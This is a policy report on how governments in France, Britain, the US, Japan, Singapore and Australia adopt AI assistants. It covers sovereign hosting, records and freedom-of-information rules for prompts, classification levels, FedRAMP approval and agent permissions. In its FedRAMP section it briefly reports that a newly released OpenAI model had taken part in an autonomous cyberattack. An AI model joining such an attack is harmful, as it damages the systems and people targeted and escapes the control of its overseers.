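France has gone further than most countries. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2026), Stéphanie Schaer, head of the state's digital directorate, DINUM, says it looks for suppliers that are not subject to foreign law and wants to be able to replace any component if a supplier fails or becomes unreliable. For sensitive data, DINUM requires SecNumCloud, a qualification that the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants to cloud services. SecNumCloud's criteria include limits on non-European ownership,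 so American companies cannot qualify in their own name.

DINUM's assistant, Assistant IA, uses models from the French company Mistral. An agreement published by the Ministère de l'Économie (2025) provided for a trial of Mistral's proprietary models until June 2026, on dedicated SecNumCloud servers run by Outscale, a subsidiary of the French software company Dassault Systèmes. About 10,000 officials in six ministries took part. DINUM reports that they sent more than 500,000 messages and uploaded more than 150,000 documents in the first six months. The average of roughly two messages per person per week suggests that many participants used the assistant only occasionally.

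On 16 June 2026 the French government opened the assistant to about a million state employees, Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026) reported. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that France should not depend on tools developed by foreign powers and had to protect the state's data, according to Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026). Alongside the new tool, the state prohibited assistants such as ChatGPT, which Imperatrice's *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026) described as a measure to protect sensitive data.

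The French arrangement fits the stated concern about foreign law well, since both the model's developer and the server operator are French. It also serves an industrial policy. Lecornu announced another €655 million in public money for AI development on the same day. In September, ministers and French software associations signed a pact, which DINUM published as *Pacte Numérique et IA*, to speed up the government's use of domestic products.

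The European Commission has used both local and rented models. In 2023 its Joint Research Centre opened an assistant that offered open-weight models on the centre's own machines and OpenAI models in Microsoft's European data centres. In October 2024 the Commission began piloting GPT@EC for its wider staff, and the data protection supervisor's staff also use it. As with the Parliament's Hub, protection depends on which model an official picks. The Commission is also buying cloud services with more protection. Google's representative told the French inquiry that the Commission had chosen S3NS, as part of a consortium, for some of its sensitive needs. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, runs Google's cloud technology in its own data centres. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote.

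Japan's Digital Agency built an assistant called Gennai and opened it to its staff in May 2025. The agency reported that about 950 people, some 80% of its employees, used it more than 65,000 times in the first three months. Gennai began with models from Anthropic and Amazon that run in Amazon's cloud, and the agency announced in October 2025 that it would add OpenAI's. In December 2025 the agency was also looking for Japanese models to add, and it planned to extend Gennai to more than 100,000 officials across the ministries from around May 2026.

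Singapore's government technologists began building Pair for public officers in early 2023. Pair used OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud, under an agreement meant to prevent both companies from seeing government data. Tens of thousands of officers had used it by 2025. Japan and Singapore gained control over access, records and the choice of model, and avoided consumer terms. But neither country gains the legal protection France is seeking as long as the models run on American companies' servers.

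### Objections to sovereign assistants

A cloud service with SecNumCloud qualification, which offers protection from foreign law, costs 25% to 40% more than the same supplier's unqualified equivalent, according to French state auditors whom Richard cites. In late 2025 the Senate considered a bill to require such protection for all public data held in the cloud. ANSSI advised that foreign powers have little interest in much of this data, and Richard doubted that small towns could manage the contracts. Her committee limited the requirement to sensitive data, exempted municipalities with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants and postponed the start to 2030. France's competition authority had also warned that a blanket requirement could hurt young European suppliers, since many could not afford the qualification.

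The domestic assistant may also be less useful. Mistral's models have generally trailed the best American ones, and Carbon (2026), in *L’État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents*, argued that the state had chosen a tool poorly suited to its employees' needs. An official who is disappointed by the approved assistant may paste a document into ChatGPT on a personal phone, where it has less protection than under a contract negotiated with an American company. But banning outside tools without offering a replacement creates the same temptation. Three French government inspectorates concluded in IGAS's *AI and the public administration* (2026) that ending unsanctioned use required giving all officials secure, general-purpose tools. They also found that French spending was low and fragmented. DINUM had committed only €8.7 million to AI between 2023 and 2025, so some of the gap in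 quality may reflect the budget.

No European government controls everything that an assistant needs. Schaer told the inquiry that Europe imports nearly 80% of its digital technology. Her directorate wants to reduce several dependencies, including the one on graphics cards, the chips that run most AI models. De Bilbao argued that no state could master the whole supply chain. That is a good argument against promising complete independence, but a weaker one against promising confidentiality, because a chip manufacturer does not normally receive the prompts its chips process and so has nothing to disclose. It could stop supplying new chips, which would threaten the service rather than the secrecy of the data. Foreign open-weight models pose a similar risk. Their developer cannot recall a copy that a government has downloaded, but it can stop publishing new versions, and the old one will gradually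 become outdated.

Few cases of the feared access have been documented, which is the strongest reason to doubt that these precautions are needed. Besides Microsoft's denial, Amazon's representative told the inquiry that no request, including those that demanded secrecy, had led the company to give the American government data belonging to a business or government outside the United States.

These statements are useful evidence about criminal warrants, which companies can usually count and often discuss, but they are less informative about section 702. At the same hearing, Google's representative said that American rules prevented the company from giving details about FISA requests, and that its published figures were broad ranges such as 0 to 500. A government with ordinary administrative data might reasonably decide that the companies' record is good enough and spend the money elsewhere.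 The record is much less reassuring for a foreign ministry, because successful surveillance of its prompts would normally stay secret.

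## Records and freedom-of-information law

The law may require a ministry to keep the prompts its staff enter into an AI assistant, since they may be evidence of how it reached its decisions. This requirement would conflict with the wishes of a ministry that wants prompts deleted immediately so that foreign authorities cannot obtain them.

Records law governs what a public body must keep and for how long, while freedom-of-information law requires it to disclose certain material on request. The two do not always cover the same material. An official may be free to delete a chat, but if a request arrives while the chat still exists, the institution may have to disclose it.

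### What makes a chat a record

In the United States, the Federal Records Act covers information in any format that an agency makes or receives under federal law or in the course of public business. The information counts as a record only if the agency has preserved it, or it is "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the agency did or because the information itself has value. Nearly everything an official types into an AI assistant at work concerns public business, so most disputes are about whether it is appropriate for preservation.

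The British Freedom of Information Act covers any recorded information that a public authority holds, or that someone else holds on its behalf, whether or not it is worth preserving. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, which the information regulator issued in May (ICO, 2026), states that the Act covers both the prompts that staff write for work and the answers they get. If an assistant stores past conversations, the authority must search them when a request covers them. Being full of errors does not exempt an answer, though the authority should tell the requester if it doubts the answer's accuracy.

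The table applies both tests to common products of an assistant. The American column follows guidance that the National Archives issued in August 2026.

| Material | US Federal Records Act | UK Freedom of Information Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Probably a record if the agency saves it in its own system and staff circulate it or use it for more than personal convenience | Covered for as long as the authority holds it |
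| Answer | Probably a record if the agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business; unused research results probably are not | Covered while held, even if it is wrong |
| Edited draft | Probably not a record if it is a rough draft that the writer never circulates; a circulated draft can be one | Covered while held, though an exemption for policy-making may apply |
| Meeting summary | Probably a record if staff circulate it or adopt it as the official account; notes for the user's own memory are not | Covered while held, usually including an official's own work notes |

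The two systems differ most over advice that an official used but did not save. Suppose an official asks an assistant whether the department should close a regional office. The answer persuades her, and she writes a recommendation without saving the chat. In Britain, a requester could ask for the chat for as long as the assistant stored it. In the United States, the recommendation would be a record, but it is unclear whether the chat would be. The National Archives lists reliance in decision-making among the signs that something is a record, but it also says that an agency has not necessarily "received" an answer that merely sits on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude.

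### The National Archives guidance of August 2026

The National Archives' memorandum of 21 August 2026, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, states that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Work-related material is a personal file if it serves only the employee's "personal convenience", for example as a reminder. The employee must not circulate it, and nobody may rely on it in a decision.

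In the memorandum's example, an employee researching a white paper asks an assistant some preliminary questions and switches on the feature that logs them. She then changes the focus of her assignment. She never saves the exchange in an agency system, shows it to anyone or uses any of it, so it is probably not a record. The chat would be harder to classify if she had written the paper from the assistant's answers.

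According to the National Archives, an agency can keep a log of all employees' AI use without turning it into a record, but if the security department extracts one employee's activity for an investigation, the extract becomes part of the case file. Agencies must also keep documents about the purchase and operation of AI platforms, copies of agency records used to train AI, and any models or code that they write or commission. Commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini are not records themselves.

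Even when material counts as a record, an agency may not have to keep it for long. If an agency needs a record for less than 180 days, it can destroy the record once that need ends, unless it has a financial or legal obligation to keep it. It can destroy a record used to create a later one as soon as the later one exists. Many prompts would fit one of these descriptions. An email or final report written with an assistant's help follows the ordinary retention schedule for emails or reports.

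People who want more chats kept have criticized the guidance. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argued that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. Marcum (2026) objected that prompts count as records only if agencies maintain them on their own systems, and that the public apparently had no chance to comment on the policy. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, noted that agencies have discretion to decide what counts as personal convenience.

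The critics are right that the guidance gives employees who want to leave no trace a reason to leave their chats in the chatbot, since whether a chat becomes a record depends partly on where the employee saves it. The law limits this by covering material that an agency should have preserved, even if no one did, and by separately requiring agencies to document their substantive decisions. But a document that gives the official reasons for a decision may not show that an assistant suggested them.

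The Archives' approach has practical advantages. Will reported that an official put the number of AI users across government at more than 3.4 million in May 2026, and most of what they type would probably not interest a historian or an auditor. Agencies have also long been allowed to discard rough notes that nobody else saw. But the comparison with notes is imperfect, because notes mostly contain the official's own thoughts, while a chat can contain outside advice that changed the official's mind.

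Other institutions have stricter rules. The U.S. Army (2025) told the owners of its AI systems to capture and manage the records those systems generate, and listed prompts among the interactions they must address. King County, Washington, treats prompts and results as public records if they relate to county business, and its staff decide how long to keep each one based on its content and function. In Australia, the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* requires staff to save AI-generated records in an official system, not just in the AI tool, along with the prompts and the name of the software. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* takes a middle course and asks agencies to decide which outputs and prompts they need to keep based on risk.

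### Quick deletion and the duty to keep

Security officers want suppliers to delete prompts quickly, and privacy officers do too, because European data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. But records officers need someone to keep a copy.

Jones Walker, a law firm, warns that a supplier's terms may leave an organisation unable to retrieve its own prompts, outputs or logs. Enid Zhou, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, examined a clause on OpenAI's services to the Department of Homeland Security that referred to the company's own data storage. According to *FedScoop* (2024), she questioned whether an agency could search records stored there to answer a freedom-of-information request.

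The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's freedom-of-information regulator, deletes all its own Copilot prompts and responses after seven days, and recordings and transcripts of Teams meetings after 21. It advises other authorities to move official information out of AI tools and into a corporate system with a suitable retention period. The two policies are compatible only if staff move all official information out of Copilot within seven days, because after that a requester can find only what employees chose to save.

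Business and government versions of assistants can reduce this dependence on individual employees by giving the institution its own copy of conversations, separate from the supplier's. The service logs each prompt and answer with the user's identity and the time. The institution's archiving software then collects the log, or the supplier stores it in the institution's own account. The institution can search this copy and applies its own retention schedule to it, while the supplier deletes its working copy after the period in the contract. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, stores conversations in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, where institutions can retain and search them with their existing email tools. OpenAI has offered ChatGPT Enterprise customers an interface for exporting conversations since 2024.

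This arrangement meets the security officer's demand on the supplier, but it gives the institution an archive of everything its staff have asked. The institution must protect that archive from intruders and limit how long it keeps personal data. In Britain, the archive would also be open to information requests, subject to exemptions. The American position is less certain because courts apply a separate test under the Freedom of Information Act, which is whether an agency created or obtained a document and controlled it when the request arrived. A log in an agency's archive could pass that test even if the National Archives did not regard it as a federal record.

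Litigation can override both the institution's and the supplier's retention schedules. The National Archives guidance does not cover evidence for lawsuits, so an agency being sued may have to keep prompts it could otherwise discard. Suppliers can also face court orders to keep data. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, and OpenAI objected on privacy grounds but failed to have the order lifted. The two sides later agreed to end the general duty from 26 September, and the court approved the agreement in October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside and continue preserving chats from certain accounts that The New York Times had identified.

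If a public body's staff used affected accounts, opposing lawyers may seek the chats preserved under such an order, but the public body cannot search them as an archive.

### Chats that officials released or withheld

In January 2025 a requester asked the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. DSIT refused. According to its *Response* (2025), the history mixed Kyle's personal chats with official ones, and only the official ones fell under the Freedom of Information Act. Separating them in the full export would have cost more than £600, the limit above which a central government department can refuse a request. DSIT suggested that the requester ask instead for a plain-text copy of the official prompts and answers.

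A request in those words arrived the same day, and the department fulfilled it on 11 March. DSIT's *Response* (2025) contains seven questions and their answers. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and which had the most listeners. He also asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. He asked twice what "digital inclusion" meant, and asked for simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum".

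None of this was sensitive, but the department accepted that Kyle held his work-related chats on its behalf, so other ministers cannot put official prompts beyond the Act by using a personal account. Because he had mixed personal and official chats, the department could lawfully refuse to release the full history. It also had to decide which chats were official, and the public could not check its selection. A separate work account would have avoided most of this sorting.

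Officials in Washington State released far more revealing material in 2025. The broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX used the state's public records law to obtain ChatGPT logs from two cities, Bellingham and Everett, which revealed much that the finished documents alone would not have. According to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), city staff had used the chatbot to write mayoral letters, grant applications and policy documents, to summarise public comments and to reply to residents and journalists. Half of one letter, in which Bellingham's mayor sought state funds for a Native American tribe, came word for word from ChatGPT. The logs also led to allegations that staff had used the chatbot to rig a bidding process.

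Other public bodies have refused to release their exchanges with AI assistants. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, turned down requests from the legal group Democracy Forward for prompts and answers they had used in making policy. HUD cited the deliberative process privilege, which protects internal discussion before a decision. Colorado Springs withheld its mayor's chats from a local television station on similar grounds and under an exemption for work that staff prepare for elected officials.

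As of September 2026, no American court had published a ruling on whether such refusals are lawful. The privilege exists largely so that officials can give frank advice without worrying about how it will look in public. That reason doesn't apply to a chatbot's answers, which weakens the case for withholding them. Withholding the prompts is easier to justify because they can expose an official's half-formed ideas, though the answers often repeat enough of a prompt to reveal those ideas too. A court could reasonably order an agency to release some chats in part.

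### President Trump's conversations with Grok

On 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the ranking (senior minority-party) members of the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to President Donald Trump about his use of AI. TIME had reported that Trump spoke at length with Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, at an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump ordered the capture a few weeks later. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) noted that there is no evidence that Grok's answer determined that decision.

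In the letter, published by the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), Raskin and Garcia argued that the prompts the President and his staff enter as part of their official duties, and the answers they receive, belong to the United States. They named Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. They requested a private briefing by 11 November on how the White House retains this material, its contracts with suppliers and its security safeguards. Wilkinson reported that they also wanted to know how the White House detects breaches of its rules and whether any past incidents had raised concern.

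The letter relies on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which covers documentary material that the President or his staff create or receive in the course of official duties. The Act excludes personal records, such as a diary not used for government business. The August guidance on "personal convenience" does not apply, because it covers only the Federal Records Act. Raskin and Garcia therefore have a good argument that a typed question about a military operation is a presidential record. A spoken conversation on a visitor's phone would be harder to classify and recover, since the only transcript might be in the visitor's account.

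An administration official replied that the White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That reply leaves open whether the White House considers these chats required records. Raw Story's *Alarm bells as Trump memo gives White House license to destroy* reported that White House counsel David Warrington had told staff about a new preservation policy, which he called a "significant departure from historical practice".

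Ranking members cannot issue subpoenas on their own, so Raskin and Garcia could not compel an answer. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) described the letter as a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face if Democrats won the House. The public can normally request presidential records only five years after a president leaves office, which for Trump's current term means 2034 at the earliest.

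### Why legislatures have different duties

Raskin and Garcia have no comparable statutory duty to keep the prompts from their own offices. The Federal Records Act excludes the House and the Senate, and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress. House rules treat a member's office papers as the member's personal property, so a representative can tell staff to delete their chats every evening unless a lawsuit or an investigation requires keeping them. Committee records belong to the House, which eventually transfers them to the National Archives and keeps most of them closed for 30 years. A committee investigator's prompt could end up in the Archives if the committee files it with the rest of the inquiry's records.

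Legislatures say such exemptions protect their independence. Constituents write to members in confidence, and members need to prepare positions without the executive or political opponents reading their drafts. In the United States, the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause also limits what courts can demand about legislative work. Because of the exemptions, Congress bases its rules on AI assistants more on secrecy than on any duty to keep records. The exemptions also make it hard for voters to learn whether a chatbot wrote a member's bill, especially because the chambers publish little about their AI policies.

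Other parliaments are more open about their administration than about their members. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers the House of Commons and the House of Lords as institutions, so someone could request the prompts of an official who manages the building. It does not cover individual members, and either House can withhold information to protect parliamentary privilege, the legal immunities that let it work without outside interference. EU law requires the European Parliament to answer requests for its documents, but the Parliament's rules include an individual member's document only if the member formally tables it. A member's chat with an assistant would normally fall outside that definition, even if a resulting amendment were public.

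Washington State's legislators have less protection. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that their individual offices must comply with the public records law under which the cities later released their ChatGPT logs.

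## Classified information, clearances and security approval

Records law applies once an official has typed something into an AI assistant. Security rules determine whether the official may type it at all, by limiting who may read the information and which computers may hold it.

### Levels of secrecy

The United States classifies information by how much its disclosure could damage national security. Under a 2009 executive order, information is Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if the damage could be "exceptionally grave". Special access programmes further restrict some classified information to an approved list of readers.

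Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is below these levels. It is not classified, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect it. Tax files, medical records, some technical drawings and plans for guarding a building can be CUI. Agencies may handle other unclassified information more freely, although not all of it is public.

Most disputes about assistants concern controlled unclassified information (CUI), which many officials handle every day and may not recognise. Hardly anyone wants to paste Top Secret reports into a consumer chatbot, and few people would object to using an assistant to shorten a press release. Some of the contracting documents that CISA's acting director uploaded to ChatGPT were CUI.

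### Clearance, system approval and need to know

A clearance is the government's judgement, after a background investigation, that a person is trustworthy enough to see information classified up to a given level. A security authorisation is a similar judgement about a computer system. Even a cleared official using an authorised system may open a classified document only if their work requires it, a condition called need to know.

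An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who is writing about a foreign navy is not allowed to paste a Secret report into the ordinary version of ChatGPT, because that system is not authorised for Secret information. She can use an assistant on her agency's Secret network, but it should not show her files on an unrelated undercover operation.

The Senate's approval of three chatbots in March 2026 left open how committee aides with clearances should use them, according to *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, a New York Times report in The Spokesman-Review. Strict protocols already keep those aides from pasting a classified briefing into a chatbot. It is less clear whether an aide may ask for background on a subject she knows about only from such a briefing, since the question itself could reveal what the briefing covered.

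### How a cloud service gets federal approval

FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for American agencies, lets many agencies reuse one assessment. A service goes through four main steps:

1. The supplier documents its security and collects evidence for it.
2. An independent assessor, whom the supplier usually pays, checks the evidence.
3. FedRAMP reviews the result and certifies the service.
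4. A senior official at each agency that wants the service, called the authorising official, decides whether to accept the remaining risk and signs an authority to operate.

FedRAMP renamed its own decision from "authorisation" to "certification" in 2026 to avoid confusion with an agency's decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP does not accept risk on an agency's behalf, so a certified assistant can still be off limits at a particular department.

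The 2026 rules also replaced three levels with four classes. The table's last column lists assistants certified as of early November 2026 under 20x, FedRAMP's new and faster process.

| Class | Former level | Intended use | Assistants certified under 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | A supplier's first step into the federal market | None of the main assistants |
| B | Low | Small-scale or light use | Gemini for Government (pilot certification) |
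| C | Moderate | Common services used across an agency | Perplexity (full), ChatGPT (pilot certification) |
| D | High | Services whose failure could cripple an agency or cost lives | None |

FedRAMP's classes set how much a supplier must disclose and how closely it must report problems. For example, the deadline for a first report of a security incident ranges from one business day for a minor incident in Class A or B to 15 minutes for a serious one in Class D. A higher class does not mean that FedRAMP has found a service more secure.

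### What 20x changed for AI products

GSA (2025) reported that FedRAMP authorisations took more than a year on average when the White House budget office ordered a reform of the programme in July 2024. Suppliers also generally needed an agency to sponsor them. A new company with no federal customers could therefore struggle to get the authorisation that would help it win one.

FedRAMP announced 20x in March 2025. Under 20x, suppliers no longer need a sponsor and replace much of the written description of their security with measurements that software can check repeatedly. In August 2025 FedRAMP began giving priority to conversational AI for everyday use by federal workers. To qualify, a supplier had to keep customers' data separate, show demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers, and be able to meet the 20x requirements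 within two months (FedRAMP, 2025).

ChatGPT Enterprise became the first product on the priority list in September 2025, and OpenAI planned to complete the lowest level by early November. On 31 December, however, GSA still expected the first three AI authorisations in January (*AI in Action*, 2025). FedRAMP was short of reviewers' time. During Phase 1, it reviewed only 13 of 26 complete applications (*20x Phase 1 Recap*), and a government shutdown stopped its meetings with suppliers for six weeks. OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise reached the Moderate level on 27 April 2026, nearly eight months after it joined the list.

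GSA reported in August 2025 that authorisations now took about five weeks. That figure probably covers only FedRAMP's own work, since FedRAMP (2025) described a cut in "final review time" to under 30 days. It would exclude the supplier's preparation and each agency's later decision.

FedRAMP 20x left its pilot stage in June 2026. In November, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that Perplexity, an assistant that searches the web and cites what it finds, was the first product to earn a full Class C certification under the new rules. Anthropic was among the suppliers of nearly 100 products that had started the 20x process. The older process closes to new applicants in June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). It is still the only way to reach Class D, although FedRAMP (2026) proposed requirements for a 20x pilot at that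 level in October.

Agencies can also use a model through another company's approved cloud. By mid-2025 they could use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's government cloud and Claude through Amazon's, so they did not always have to wait for a supplier's own product to be approved before using its model.

### The Pentagon's impact levels

The Defense Department adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from DISA, the agency that runs the department's networks, sorts information into four impact levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. The department merged levels 1 and 3 into the others.

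| Impact level | Information | Minimum FedRAMP level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information that is not CUI | Moderate |
| 4 | CUI | Moderate |
| 5 | CUI that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | High |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | High, on a cloud that stands alone or connects only to Secret networks |

Separate policies cover information classified above Secret. At levels 4 to 6, the data must stay in places under US jurisdiction, and the system's administrators must be US citizens, nationals or other "US persons", a term that includes permanent residents.

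An assessor that the department recognises first tests the service against these extra requirements. DISA then grants a provisional authorisation, which makes the service eligible for use. A military unit or office can start using the service only after its authorising official signs an authority to operate, as explained in *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a guide from Knox Systems, which sells help with this process.

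These rules also cover mistakes. An employee who pastes a Secret paragraph into an unclassified assistant causes a "spill", and security staff have to find every copy, including those in chat histories, logs and backups. DISA recommends encrypting stored data with keys that only the department holds. The department can then make the copies unreadable by destroying the keys, without relying on the supplier. If an application cannot work this way, the authorising official has to accept that a spill may be impossible to clean up reliably.

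### How Australia divides the work

Australia's levels run from OFFICIAL through OFFICIAL: Sensitive, which resembles CUI, to PROTECTED, SECRET and TOP SECRET. As in the United States, an independent assessor examines a cloud service. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, approves the assessors, who only report their findings. An official at each agency reads the report and decides whether to authorise the system. For systems up to SECRET this is normally the agency's chief information security officer, while the head of the Signals Directorate decides on TOP SECRET systems.

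Australia gave up its central list of certified cloud services in 2020, so a new assistant does not have to wait in one national queue as it does at FedRAMP. But each agency has to understand a long technical report, which is difficult for a small agency with few security specialists, and two agencies can reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

### Why assistants strain the rules

Classification rules developed around documents. Someone writes a document, marks it and stores it on a system approved for that marking. An AI assistant can disrupt this process even when everyone follows the instructions.

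American rules allow the government to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. For example, a military unit's leave calendar, fuel orders and hotel bookings may all be unclassified, but an assistant could use them to work out the date and place of a secret deployment when an officer asks what the unit will be doing in May. That answer may be Secret, and it would be on a system not authorised to hold Secret information. People could always piece such facts together, but it took time and some skill. An assistant with access to shared files can do it in seconds for someone who did not realise the question was sensitive.

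Answers drawn from classified files are also difficult to mark. A person who summarises a classified document must carry its markings over to the summary. If an assistant reads twenty documents and uses two, the cautious approach is to mark the answer at the highest level found in any of the twenty, but that would keep a lot of harmless text from people who could use it. A lower marking requires someone to check which document each fact came from, which takes up part of the time the assistant saved.

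In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot in which AI will help manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). According to the memo behind it, outdated procedures have caused "dysfunction" in the present system. Errors would matter, because the AI could expose a secret by marking it too low or hide information from colleagues by marking it too high.

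The need-to-know rule limits how an agency can train a model. A model trained on all of an agency's Secret files could repeat parts of them to any user, including people with no need to see them. It is safer to keep the files out of the training data and, for each question, search only those the user is allowed to open.

### Microsoft's engineers in China

Security rules also apply to the people who maintain a service. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, which held information at impact levels 4 and 5. The engineers could not log in themselves, so they sent instructions to "digital escorts", cleared workers in the United States who entered the commands for them. Some escorts lacked the expertise to recognise a harmful command.

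The person typing met the rule about US persons, but the overseas engineer telling them what to type did not. Microsoft said that its overseas engineors had no direct access to customers' data, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the arrangement to steal data. Within days of the report, the company stopped using engineers in China for this work. In September 2025 the Pentagon barred its cloud suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and required technically qualified escorts for other foreign workers.

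The reporting was about cloud maintenance in general, not AI, but the same weakness would be serious for an AI assistant because an engineer with enough control over the server might be able to read decrypted prompts.

ProPublica later found that a security plan Microsoft submitted to the department in early 2025 mentioned escorts but not that the engineers were in China. The formal review therefore did not reveal this crucial fact, even though the department had used the service for years.

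### Assistants for restricted information

Agencies usually handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) with a government version of an assistant whose supplier meets the extra requirements for the relevant level. For classified information, the supplier can install a copy of the model on servers in a network isolated from the internet. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had done this with GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies. The model could read their files but did not learn from them.

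Isolation keeps prompts away from the supplier's ordinary staff, but cleared workers have to maintain the system, and each new version of the model has to pass security checks before it enters the network. The assistant also cannot search the web. Staff on a classified network may therefore have an older model and less current information than on their phones.

An agency can also run an open-weight model on its own machines. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025) describes a toolkit for this from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. The toolkit can summarise what documents say about a given subject, search a collection and sort thousands of public comments, and it works on networks with no outside connection. Maiya demonstrated it only on public data, such as defence legislation and research grants, so the paper shows that the method is practical but not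 how well it works on classified files. The toolkit can also send prompts to commercial models, and switching from a local model to Claude takes one line of code. On a computer with an outside connection, prompts stay on the agency's machines only if the toolkit is set to use a local model.

### The Pentagon's shared platform

The largest of these projects is GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, and all three are cleared for impact level 5. They may therefore handle CUI but not classified information. Gemini's approval by the Pentagon does not depend on its Class B pilot certification under 20x. Claude is absent because of the department's dispute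 with Anthropic.

Around 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before 2025, mostly through models built in-house. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026), a senior official said that 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil by September 2026, and that about half a million used it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure the same week. The two figures conflict unless the officials counted users differently or used data from different dates. By either count, about half the workforce or more has tried the platform.

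The department plans to put commercial models on its Secret and Top Secret networks and into special access programmes. Some classified work already uses them. Vincent reported that in September 2026 officials expected to move all of that work off Anthropic's models by October.

### Does approval take too long?

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil. In June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) gave a launch date, which then slipped by nearly two months. Security testing accounted for some of the time between announcement and launch, though contracts and technical work may have too. Suppliers release new models every few months, so a review of this length can leave staff with models a generation old. Some may turn to personal accounts in the meantime.

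Much of the delay at FedRAMP did not improve security. Applications waited because there were too few reviewers, the government had shut down, or no agency would sponsor them. The Army is trying to shorten its own queue with Project Gatekeeper, a software approval scheme that went live in October 2026 and will soon use advanced AI models for security tests, according to Mitchell's *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (2026).

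One reason for caution is that wrongly rejecting an assistant is easier to correct than wrongly approving one. An agency can approve a rejected assistant a few months later, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a secret to a foreign intelligence service. A mistake by FedRAMP can also affect many agencies, because they rely on the same certification. Under rules FedRAMP (2026) issued in June, an agency may not demand extra security information from a certified supplier unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. This spares suppliers from answering the same questions dozens of times, but it gives agencies fewer chances to notice what FedRAMP overlooked.

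AI products also change after approval. In August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through the already authorised ChatGPT Enterprise. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that one of those models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack only weeks before. FedRAMP mainly examines how a supplier protects its cloud, and a new model can behave differently while those protections stay the same. Under the 2026 rules, suppliers must give 30 business days' notice of a change that introduces substantial new risks, but may report lesser changes afterwards. The supplier initially judges which kind of change a new model is.

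Cutting queues and sponsorship requirements therefore seems to weaken security only slightly, especially for services that handle low-risk information. Slow review is easier to justify at impact level 5 and above, provided that reviewers use the time to examine who can reach the servers and how each new model behaves. The Pentagon's experience with Microsoft shows that even in a long process, reviewers can miss who has access to the servers.

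## Why agents face tighter limits than chatbots

Reviewers who authorise an assistant mostly examine the system it runs on. If the assistant is an agent, the institution also has to decide what it may open, change and send. POPVOX Foundation's *Keeping Pace*, a newsletter for congressional staff, distinguishes embedded agents from autonomous ones. An embedded agent works inside a program such as Word or Outlook, helps with one task at a time and needs the user to be present. An autonomous agent can do a whole job, such as managing an inbox and sending replies, while the user is away.

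### An agent's permissions

Suppose a caseworker in a senator's office wants a summary of the week's complaints about delayed passports. With a chatbot, she finds the letters and pastes them in. An agent would search her mailbox and the office's shared drives itself, usually with her permissions, so it could open anything she can.

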